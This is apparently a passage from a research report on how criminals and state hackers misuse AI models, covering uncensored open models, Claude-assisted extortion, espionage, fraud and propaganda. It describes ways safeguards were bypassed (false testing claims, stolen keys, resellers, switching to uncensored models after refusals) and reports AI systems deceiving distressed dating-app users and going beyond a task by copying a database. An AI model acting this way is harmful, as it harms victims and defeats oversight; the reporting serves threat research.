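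Forums provide some evidence that criminals are interested in uncensored models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, a 2025 survey, concluded that criminals were turning to them as well as to criminal chatbots and jailbreaks. The researchers found an uncensored chatbot advertised on the hacking forum Dread, and showed that a freely available uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 would write a phishing email. They did not link an uncensored model to a particular victim.

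Lin, Li and their colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums, of which 32 concerned uncensored models. About 20 of these promoted finished products, including chatbots such as WormGPT. In the rest, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute. A criminal who followed their advice would not appear in any study of what sellers offer, so the small number of listings doesn't mean few criminals use these models.

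10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious. Nine were dedicated malware generators. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent. In the earlier study, two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 similar applications. They judged that 14 were built for malicious services, all of which involved explicit role-play or storytelling rather than hacking.

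The gap between 25 percent and 6 percent may partly reflect a change in the software over time. But the two teams also defined malice differently, and one used a language model to make the classification. Neither figure measures crime, since publishing a hacking tool doesn't prove that anyone has used it in an attack.

According to 10a Labs, developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the automated removal software appeared, so a growing supply of models does not fully explain it. Uncensored models were becoming easier to install at the time, which probably mattered more to most developers than the number of models available.

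Other evidence is anecdotal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that several X users said they had made pornography with altered models. It also reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, found the message, which is concerning but doesn't establish that the person used such a model, got accurate answers or planned to act on them.

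In April 2026 the counterterrorism research centre NCITE demonstrated altered models to members of the US House of Representatives. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market". WYSU noted that people can download it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public websites. Such demonstrations are good evidence of what the models will write, but they can't show who is using them.

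### LAMEHUG and other ordinary open models

The best-documented state attack with an open-weight model used a model whose refusals had not been removed. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described the attack in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (July 2025). Someone used a hacked email account to pose as a ministry official and send government bodies an attachment containing malware, which CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google attributed the malware to APT28 without that qualification.

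The malware was disguised as an image-making program. While the victim used it, the program sent short task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight coding models. The model returned Windows commands, which the malware ran without checking them. The commands collected details of the computer and its network, along with documents from the victim's folders, and the malware sent everything to a server the attackers controlled. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

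Neither CERT-UA nor Google mentions a refusal, a jailbreak or any alteration to the model. The malware prompted Qwen for commands to list a computer's hardware and copy office documents into a folder, which are routine tasks for system administrators. These requests were unlikely to trigger a refusal, and a closed model might well have complied too, as Gemini did for HONESTCUE. The case therefore provides very little evidence about uncensored models, although it is a clear example of a state attack using an open-weight model.

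APT28 could have run Qwen on its own server, but its malware used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. This gave up the main advantage of an open-weight model, because Hugging Face could have revoked the tokens and defenders could have looked for the traffic. Perhaps the group already had the tokens and did not want to maintain a server. CERT-UA did not say how many officials opened the attachment or how many documents the group obtained.

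Anthropic has described a Chinese military researcher, whom it tracks as GTG-17002, who ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Self-hosting kept requests to that model away from outside companies, but that doesn't mean the researcher had removed the model's refusals. The researcher also still found Claude useful, despite the risk of losing the account.

### Do stronger safeguards push criminals to open models?

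Some people argue that strict safeguards on commercial models achieve little because criminals will move to open ones. If they are right, refusals mostly inconvenience honest users, and developers can no longer monitor the people they most need to watch. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after a refusal, but the public evidence contains very few such cases.

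Cisco Talos found the clearest case in logs it published in August 2026. A Spanish-speaking hacker had set up an agent with the persona of a criminal penetration tester and wanted it to find flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. The model objected, and the hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. Once it had a working method, the agent went through a list of targets on its own and wrote reports on what it found.

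The refusal delayed the hacker, but in at least one case the agent went beyond looking for flaws and copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. It also prepared a withdrawal, though Talos did not say that the withdrawal went through.

The Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. It is a weaker example than it first appears, because the user already had a plan when they approached ChatGPT in mid-October 2025. The plan had six elements, including negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report that had broadly the same structure.

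OpenAI doesn't know who or what completed the plan. In other reports, the user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and that AI was useful for monitoring, translation and writing. OpenAI could not confirm those claims, and nothing it published shows that the refused request went to either model. The user also claimed that the province had 300 people working on influence operations. Any of them could have finished the plan, since the outline already had six parts. Even if a model did help, the reports named ordinary Chinese models, not uncensored versions.

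OpenAI found posts that matched the campaign, but they attracted almost no attention. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular image it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user said the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

Many threat actors go to considerable trouble to keep using commercial models, which is evidence against the displacement argument. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that they were seeking anonymous access to premium versions through relays and automated registration. They would have little reason to do so if a free open model served them equally well. The criminal chatbots that ThreatDown traced also ran on models from mainstream providers, even though their sellers could have used open models and avoided the risk of being cut off.

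Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos logs used "mostly closed AI models". However, the logs came from mainstream applications, so they would probably not include a hacker who used only a local model.

Talos reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 survey, on a different basis. It thought criminals were increasingly drawn to uncensored models, but that these models required too much computing power to be practical for many people. This, together with fraud in the market for criminal chatbots, led many criminals back to jailbreaking legitimate models. Talos did not count how many had moved in either direction.

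Lin, Li and their colleagues identified 52 commercial websites built on uncensored models, and about 71 percent of them also offered closed models or models with safeguards. One subscription site for erotic role-play gave its higher-paying members access to GPT-4. Its customers presumably wanted better writing in some conversations and fewer refusals in others.

Some users respond to a refusal by switching models, but not necessarily to an open one. Another commercial model is often the easiest to try, as it was for Zhipu's researchers and the developers of the virologists' platform.

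### What an actor gives up

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. A hacker who needed only the abilities that the best closed models had in March or April could probably have got them from an open model, without an account that a provider could ban. Someone who needed the newest abilities still had to use a closed model and deal with its safeguards.

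The delay matters more for some tasks than for others. APT28's malware needed a few Windows commands, which an open model could already supply in 2025. A scammer who wants fluent messages in Indonesian doesn't need the latest model either. Finding an unknown flaw and breaking into a well-defended network is harder, and a six-month advantage may decide whether an agent succeeds.

The gap between commercial and open models used to be easier to see. In their study of the criminal chatbots of 2023, Lin and colleagues compared two uncensored open models with two older OpenAI models that answered without filtering. The OpenAI models were better at writing malicious code and creating phishing emails and websites. Criminals therefore had a strong reason to prefer the OpenAI models, even though the company could withdraw them and later did.

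Epoch AI's estimate concerns the best open models, which most people can't run at home. Larger models generally give better results but need more powerful machines. In the 10a Labs collection, 41 percent of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. The exposed computers in the SentinelLABS survey most often ran models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A lone fraudster with a laptop is therefore further behind than the estimated six or seven months, while a state agency with its own servers may be close to that figure. A criminal can rent a server, but the rental company may then be able to identify them.

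Removing a model's refusals seems to reduce its abilities only slightly. Sokhansanj cites research in which altered models performed nearly as well as the originals on general tests. Downloading altered models is risky, however, because attackers can hide malicious code in the files. According to Talos, researchers have found models on Hugging Face that contained malware, so a criminal who downloads an uncensored model from a stranger may infect their own computer.

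Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of closed ones. It also reported that restricted access, high costs and criminals' lack of a reason to change tactics were becoming weaker barriers to their use of AI.

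## Break-ins, data theft and extortion carried out with AI help

In the best-documented break-ins, attackers mostly relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. AI models let them work faster and attack more organisations at once. Investigators usually describe the damage in more detail than how the attackers got around the models' safeguards, and in several cases they don't mention any bypass.

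Counts of "targets" can overstate the number of break-ins, because an attacker may scan an organisation and never get in. The hackers behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The public also rarely learns whether a victim paid a ransom or what happened to the people named in the stolen files.

### Extortion with Claude Code in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic says the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

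Claude scanned thousands of VPN systems, which let staff reach their employer's network from outside, and identified the vulnerable ones. During the break-ins, it collected passwords and advised the criminal on getting further into each network. It also rewrote hacking tools to get past Windows' built-in antivirus software and, when the first attempts failed, disguised them as Microsoft programs. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and export-controlled documents.

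The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, rather than encrypting victims' files and charging for the key as ransomware gangs traditionally do. Claude analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom amounts, then wrote notes citing each victim's accounts, headcount and industry regulations. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually due within two or three days, although Anthropic says elsewhere that some exceeded $500,000. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the individuals in the files.

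Claude started by reading a file in which the criminal listed preferred methods and falsely claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts. Within those preferences, Claude decided how to get into networks and which data to take.

That story could explain the scanning and perhaps the password theft, but an authorised tester wouldn't need ransom notes, and Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude wrote them. Its simulated example of a session mentions that the criminal had bypassed safety measures and turned off confirmations, but not how. Anthropic also doesn't report whether anyone paid a ransom.

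### Ransomware from a seller with little skill

A second criminal in the 2025 report, a seller based in Britain whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, used Claude to write conventional ransomware. From at least January 2025, the seller advertised it on criminal forums for $400, or $800 for a kit with a control panel. A separate tool for hiding Windows programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The ransomware could encrypt files on a computer and on shared network drives, and it deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps.

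Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption, or fixed it when it failed, without Claude. It inferred this from the seller's conversations with Claude, and such conversations are fairly good evidence of what someone doesn't understand. The evidence of harm is much weaker, since Anthropic names no buyers or victims. The seller advertised the products as being for education and research only, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the seller told Claude the same thing or got past its safeguards in some other way.

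A Russian-speaking malware developer in the same report knew Windows well but still relied on Claude to write the code. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, within two hours of Claude generating them. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and Anthropic took them as a sign that the malware might already be in use. The uploads don't prove this, because developers also upload their own files to see whether antivirus programs recognise them.

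### Espionage in Vietnam, Ukraine and Europe

State-linked hackers have used Claude for advice and to run their attacks. For nine months, a Chinese threat actor used it to write scanning tools, analyse the results and plan how to move through networks in Vietnam. Anthropic believes the actor got into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. It does not say how many victims there were, and it does not describe the stolen data or any bypass of Claude's safeguards.

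Claude did much more of the work for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor whose activity matches public reporting on the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The actor mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and European defence bodies and military drone makers. AI workflows registered web domains, set up phishing sites, sent phishing emails and monitored for victims who responded.

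Other agents monitored whether security products recognised the actor's malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then redeployed it. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise a tool, because the attacker has to write a new one. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", a capable attacker can now do this faster than defenders can respond, but it doesn't publish how long a rebuild took.

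The actor copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system. Over several days of reverse engineering, it worked out the system's parts and suppliers and learned about an unannounced product.

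The actor took control of the settings of at least three firms that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic, and prepared fake prompts that would install malware on their phones and laptops. The actor also linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to its own hidden browsers and turned off read receipts so that the victims would not notice. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

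The largest theft of personal records took place in North Africa. The actor used stolen credentials to take over the central account server of a government technology authority, then stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic counted organisations that appeared in the actor's planning and reconnaissance as well as in live attacks, so the actor may have broken into fewer. But Anthropic does not seem to have counted every scan, because the actor scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies.

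People chose the targets and refined the workflows, while scheduled jobs automatically renewed stolen access and copied cloud files. Anthropic doesn't describe a pretext, a jailbreak or stolen access to Claude.

### ShinyHunters and their victims' customers

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals it suspects are affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. They often broke into companies using exposed passwords or keys. One French-speaking member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for such credentials. Most of the confirmed breaches linked to that member began with credentials found this way.

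The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They put the material on a public website to pressure the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems with tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied. They also told an energy company they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't confirm that they could.

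Companies that provide software over the internet were especially valuable targets because each holds data for many others. After breaking into one such provider, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. The tokens gave access to more than 40 corporate tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within a shared cloud service. AI agents did nearly all of this. In another case, an attacker used Claude to understand a provider's systems and build tools for bulk copying, and took data belonging to thousands of the provider's customers.

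The affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it explore the network and write the necessary programs. Many affiliates did not understand the systems they had broken into. One attack went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. People still handled the extortion and decided what to sell.

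In several break-ins, the affiliates found the victim's own AI keys and switched to using them for their attacks. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a non-profit organisation. Access to the keys does not explain why Claude carried out the work. In its account, Anthropic describes no jailbreak and does not give the total number of organisations the affiliates broke into.

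### The Changsha group

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the group's automated collection of foreign military and government material matches the interests of a state, but Anthropic does not identify a government customer.

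The group took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company. It also reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. It obtained citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic says the group's members did hands-on hacking only against victims in China, so the automated workflows probably retrieved the agency's records.

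Most of Claude's work for the group was research into new flaws. Agents took apart the software of security products and network appliances, suggested possible weaknesses, wrote attack programs and tested them on the group's own copies. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that the product's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. The group confirmed several new flaws in a major security product and had working attacks for several families of appliance. It tried to use attacks on the same kinds of appliance against government organisations in several countries.

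The research may have continued for so long because it resembled legitimate security work, but Anthropic describes no bypass of any kind.

### A lone hacktivist and a database of opponents

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic, which tracks the attacker as GTG-50029, counted 42 targets and confirmed that the attacker broke into at least 14. It estimates that the attacker took 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases.

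The files included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data and student applications, some from minors. On one campaign-management platform, agents used an exposed search function to extract about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions. Claude also helped develop and debug an attack that used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw to create a false administrator account on at least four websites.

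The attacker left a backdoor on one victim's site and contaminated the backups, so restoring them would have let the attacker back in. At a media outlet, an inserted script profiled thousands of readers' browsers while the attacker looked for the editors' logins.

The worst harm may have come after the break-ins. The attacker built a search engine that combined the newly stolen files with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, including national health identifiers and justice records. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone used it to harass or attack them, but no one can make the records private again once others have copied them.

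The hacktivist relied on stolen API keys throughout, using software that rotated between them and had several AI models check one another's findings. The published account does not cover how the hacktivist dealt with refusals, if there were any.

### A zero-day that criminals may never have used

There is good evidence that criminals had AI help in the case of the two-factor authentication flaw that Google made public in May 2026, but there is no known victim. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the criminals' script worked against a popular open-source, web-based program for managing computer systems.

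An attacker would still have needed a valid username and password, since the flaw only removed the second check. The developer had written an exception that wrongly trusted certain users. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they can miss code like this, which runs without error. A language model can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the program does, so Google considers models well suited to finding such mistakes.

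Google warned the software's maker and believes that it may have prevented the attack. Whether the criminals bypassed a model's safeguards is unknown.

### Google's autumn 2026 cases

The clearest example of speed in Google's September report is an attack by the credential thieves TeamPCP. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, the group used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and launch a large theft of credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider adds that the attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems and ran the campaign from there, so the hostile traffic came from a legitimate business. AI agents fixed errors and changed network addresses without waiting for a person. The campaign collected thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

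Neither account names the chatbot or mentions a refusal. Running the scans from a victim's cloud hid them from the organisations under attack, but not necessarily from an AI developer.

In November Google reported a more autonomous system. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server on which a group of agents ran. With no person involved, the agents compared popular web applications before and after each security update to work out what it had fixed, wrote an attack, and ran it against systems whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

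These flaws were already known, so the system did not have to discover previously unknown ones. The server also held data stolen from victims, but it is unclear from the account whether the automated attacks obtained it. Other scripts on the server guessed passwords and removed backdoors left by rival hackers. A note in Russian described the system as a pilot. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, but Google did not say how many of these the system broke into. The system was connected to several commercial and locally run models, any of which might have done the work.

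North Korean hackers attacked cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe by posing as recruiters, using AI-generated photographs, and persuading targets to run malicious "diagnostic" programs. Once inside, according to Help Net Security, they changed the companies' Claude Code settings so that starting it would download a backdoor. This step required no jailbreak because the hackers did not ask the model for anything. The published account gives no figure for stolen money.

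Google also found that new zero-day exploits rose to 22 in August 2026, from an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but a monthly total can't show how much. Models produce a lot of attack code that fails. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security teams had to check them all.

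### South Korean banks and ConnectWise

Two campaigns in September and October 2026 used the same freely available attack framework, which can run on almost any language model. The first hit South Korean banks, at least nine of which have reported attacks or appeared in local reports of them since late September, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Shinhan Bank said the attackers obtained personal information on about 25,000 customers, and Kookmin Bank reported 119. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* gives a figure of 40,000 people for Yegaram Savings Bank.

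The attacker reportedly entered one bank through a service that lets brokers check on loan applications, and another through a system for employees' phones. South Korea's financial regulator warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams. The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's servers and judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. CrowdStrike has not established that the same person attacked all nine banks.

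The framework looked for flaws and broke into particular services, mostly with a DeepSeek model that the attacker probably reached through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. The attacker also asked Claude where criminals sell Korean data and asked for a CV that presented the campaign's results as security research. But some of the Claude Code sessions ran on models from Zhipu and xAI, so Claude did not necessarily answer every request made there. None of the accounts describes a model refusing a request.

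In the second campaign, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese state targeted hundreds of organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group first tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. None of the more than 151,000 attempts succeeded.

The group had far more success with credentials stolen from ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software. ConnectWise's customers had already given its applications access to their organizations' Microsoft cloud accounts, called tenants, so the agents could sign in as those applications without a user's password. The agents tried more than 2,250 tenants. The security company Huntress counted more than 300 with successful sign-ins, and in one of them an application gave itself the highest administrator role. Some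 attacks gained privileged access in under three hours.

ConnectWise took several cloud services offline, including backups, and needed days to restore them. It found no sign that the attackers had reached the backup data. Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed but that it gained lasting high-level access at many organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack*. How the group stole the ConnectWise credentials remains unknown. The press accounts don't name the model behind the agents, so we can't tell from them whether it had safeguards or whether those failed.

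By 13 November the FBI was warning that attackers had used the framework since at least August against companies and public bodies in healthcare, defence, energy and other fields. Google said such frameworks are noisy and leave recognisable traces. It expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

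### Victims and bypasses compared

In the table, "not described" means that the published accounts mention no bypass, which doesn't establish that there was none.

| Case | Targets attempted | Targets entered | Data taken | Route past safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-2002, extortion | At least 17 potentially affected | No separate count | Identity, bank and patient data; export-controlled documents | Claim of authorised testing in a stored file |
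| GTG-5004, ransomware seller | None reported | None reported | None reported | Not described |
| Chinese actor in Vietnam | No count | Apparently telecoms, government and agricultural systems | Not specified | Not described |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 | Mail copied from at least 8 | Over 300,000 identity records, mailboxes, drone technology | Not described |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No total | No total; one breach exposed about 200 customers | Over a terabyte from one company; over 2,100 token sets in another attack | Stolen keys for some attacks |
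| GTG-10007, Changsha group | About 50 | At least 3 | Student data and citizens' contact details | Not described |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 | 12 to 26 gigabytes, including political records | Stolen keys throughout |
| Criminal zero-day | Mass attack planned | None known | None known | Unknown; model not identified |
| TeamPCP, six-hour campaign | No count | At least 1 cloud environment | Thousands of credentials | Not described |
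| Automated exploit server | French websites, no count | No count | Victim data of unspecified size | Not described |
| South Korean banks | At least 9 | At least 3 reported data leaks | Data on about 65,000 people | DeepSeek probably reached through a reseller |
| Storm-0940 and ConnectWise | Over 2,250 tenants | Over 300 tenants with successful sign-ins | Not specified | Not described |

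## Fraud, propaganda, sexual images, weapons and biology

Outside hacking, the published cases range from dating apps that deceived at least 25,000 people to a guided rocket that seems to have failed in a field test. Many of the people behind them did not need a jailbreak, because their requests looked like ordinary office work, conversation or science. Others used models with weak safeguards or none.

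### North Korean workers in Western jobs

North Korea earns foreign currency by getting its IT workers hired for remote jobs under false names. The FBI estimates that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of these workers relied on Claude to get the jobs and then to do them.

The workers used Claude to invent career histories, tailor applications and prepare for interviews, and also during coding tests. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with already having a job. They mostly wanted help with web pages and other programming, but they also asked about emails to colleagues and office customs. Anthropic's reconstructed examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley means.

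Anthropic concluded that the North Korean IT workers using Claude could not write basic code or professional English on their own. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy. If Claude can replace some of that training, North Korea can deploy more workers, and each may be able to hold several jobs at once. But Anthropic saw only workers who used Claude, and the least skilled probably used it most, so its records can't show how much North Korean IT workers in general depend on AI.

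The employers were apparently satisfied with the work. The harm was that they unknowingly paid a sanctioned government and gave its workers access to their systems. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many companies were involved or how much they paid, and it doesn't mention a jailbreak. A North Korean's request to explain the code for a settings page looks like anyone else's, so only checks on the account holder were likely to stop it. Anthropic doesn't explain how the workers got past those checks.

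### Romance and legal scams from Cambodia

The romance scam against Indonesian men that OpenAI described in February 2026 began with paid social media advertisements for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. The scammers wrote the advertisements with ChatGPT and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A link led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram.

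There, some replies were automated and others came from scammers using ChatGPT. The scammers persuaded the men to pay for a series of "missions", such as buying a VIP card or covering a hotel deposit, with each payment larger than the last. They invented a final fee before blocking a victim. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI gives this as $12,000, but it was closer to $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

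ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and compiled daily reports estimating how much the scammers could take from each victim at the end of the scam. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though its main evidence is what the scammers typed.

A second network, also very likely in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's internet crime centre, and offered to recover the victims' losses. The scammers claimed the International Criminal Court supervised their work. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then demanded deposits, consultation fees or a 15 percent "service fee" in advance. They also sent confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere.

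The scammers' messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars each, though OpenAI could not verify this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had publicly warned about the scam, which the FBI said targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

OpenAI describes no jailbreak in either case. The fake lawyers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, which is an ordinary request. But OpenAI's models also produced lawyers' registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Forgeries like these are much easier to recognize as misuse, and OpenAI doesn't explain why its safeguards didn't stop them.

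### Dating apps with invented partners

A China-based app studio automated far more of its deception. Anthropic, which tracks the studio as GTG-15001, found that it had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or about 94 messages each if the true total is close to 25,000.

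The apps targeted users in the United States, who had to buy in-app coins after using up their quota of messages and matches. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the studio paid per message, video call or social media follow. These workers did what Claude could not, such as appearing live on video, which helped convince suspicious users. But they usually replied to messages by tapping one of three responses suggested by another company's model. The software invented likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

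The studio reached Claude through resellers, which got it past Anthropic's regional and account checks. The studio doesn't seem to have needed a jailbreak for the conversations. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in an individual conversation showed that the studio was charging people who believed they were talking to a human. It instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated.

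Claude noticed the harm in a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it stayed in character. Its training to refuse failed in those cases without any further trick from the operator. Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost.

In 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot that sold scammers access to several AI models for writing romance-scam messages. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to improve an invitation-only shop for stolen payment cards. The shop's software spread its card checks across three services and delayed some of them to avoid detection. Anthropic does not say how many victims either business had.

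### Measuring the reach of propaganda

Companies that expose propaganda campaigns often rate them on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. A Category One campaign stays in one community on one platform. A Category Two campaign either appears on several platforms or spreads between communities on one, and a Category Three campaign does both. In Category Four, mainstream media have carried the campaign's material, and in Category Five, celebrities or other prominent people have amplified it. A Category Six campaign provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

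According to Anthropic, the French advertising agency's roughly 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of journalists who did not exist. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real news, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response, so Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

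The Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. Its operator used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it daily on FM. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it. The operator forged letters from the country's defence ministry and gendarmerie, and had Claude write employment contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president and to Russia.

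The difference in reach had little to do with AI. The French agency had to attract readers to unknown websites, while the Russian operator already had a transmitter and listeners. All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group had created and funded the radio station in 2017, years before Claude existed. Anthropic doesn't say how many people listened or whether the broadcasts changed anyone's mind.

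OpenAI found that one prompt had produced seven posts linked to the pro-Russian media network Rybar, and that six different X accounts had each published one of them. The most popular post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Since the same model wrote all the posts at the same time, the accounts' popularity probably explains most of the difference in views.

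An operation can get a high rating without reaching a large audience. OpenAI put two small operations at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of their articles. One operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The other criticised the United States and its allies in Africa, often under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found 53 articles credited to him but no credible evidence that he existed.

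The scale can also understate the danger to individuals. The network aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK got only a Category Two rating. It cloned a real activist's Telegram account, used Claude to analyse about 8,400 of his posts, and then used the model to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise AI was involved. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, where a link to the MEK can lead to prison.

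Safeguards blocked some propaganda requests but did not stop most of the work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that posed as Americans angry about data centres and electricity prices. ChatGPT wrote their comments but refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. OpenAI rated both campaigns in the report Category One.

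A Turkish company got past some of Claude's refusals while building an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. When Claude identified one of the company's documents as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same tools. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts, and its operators had the electoral data to target voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that the platform reached a real audience.

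### Sexual images and altered open models

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation legally permitted to examine child sexual abuse material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says that 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 in 2024. About 65 percent of the videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal videos the foundation saw. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse material it finds.

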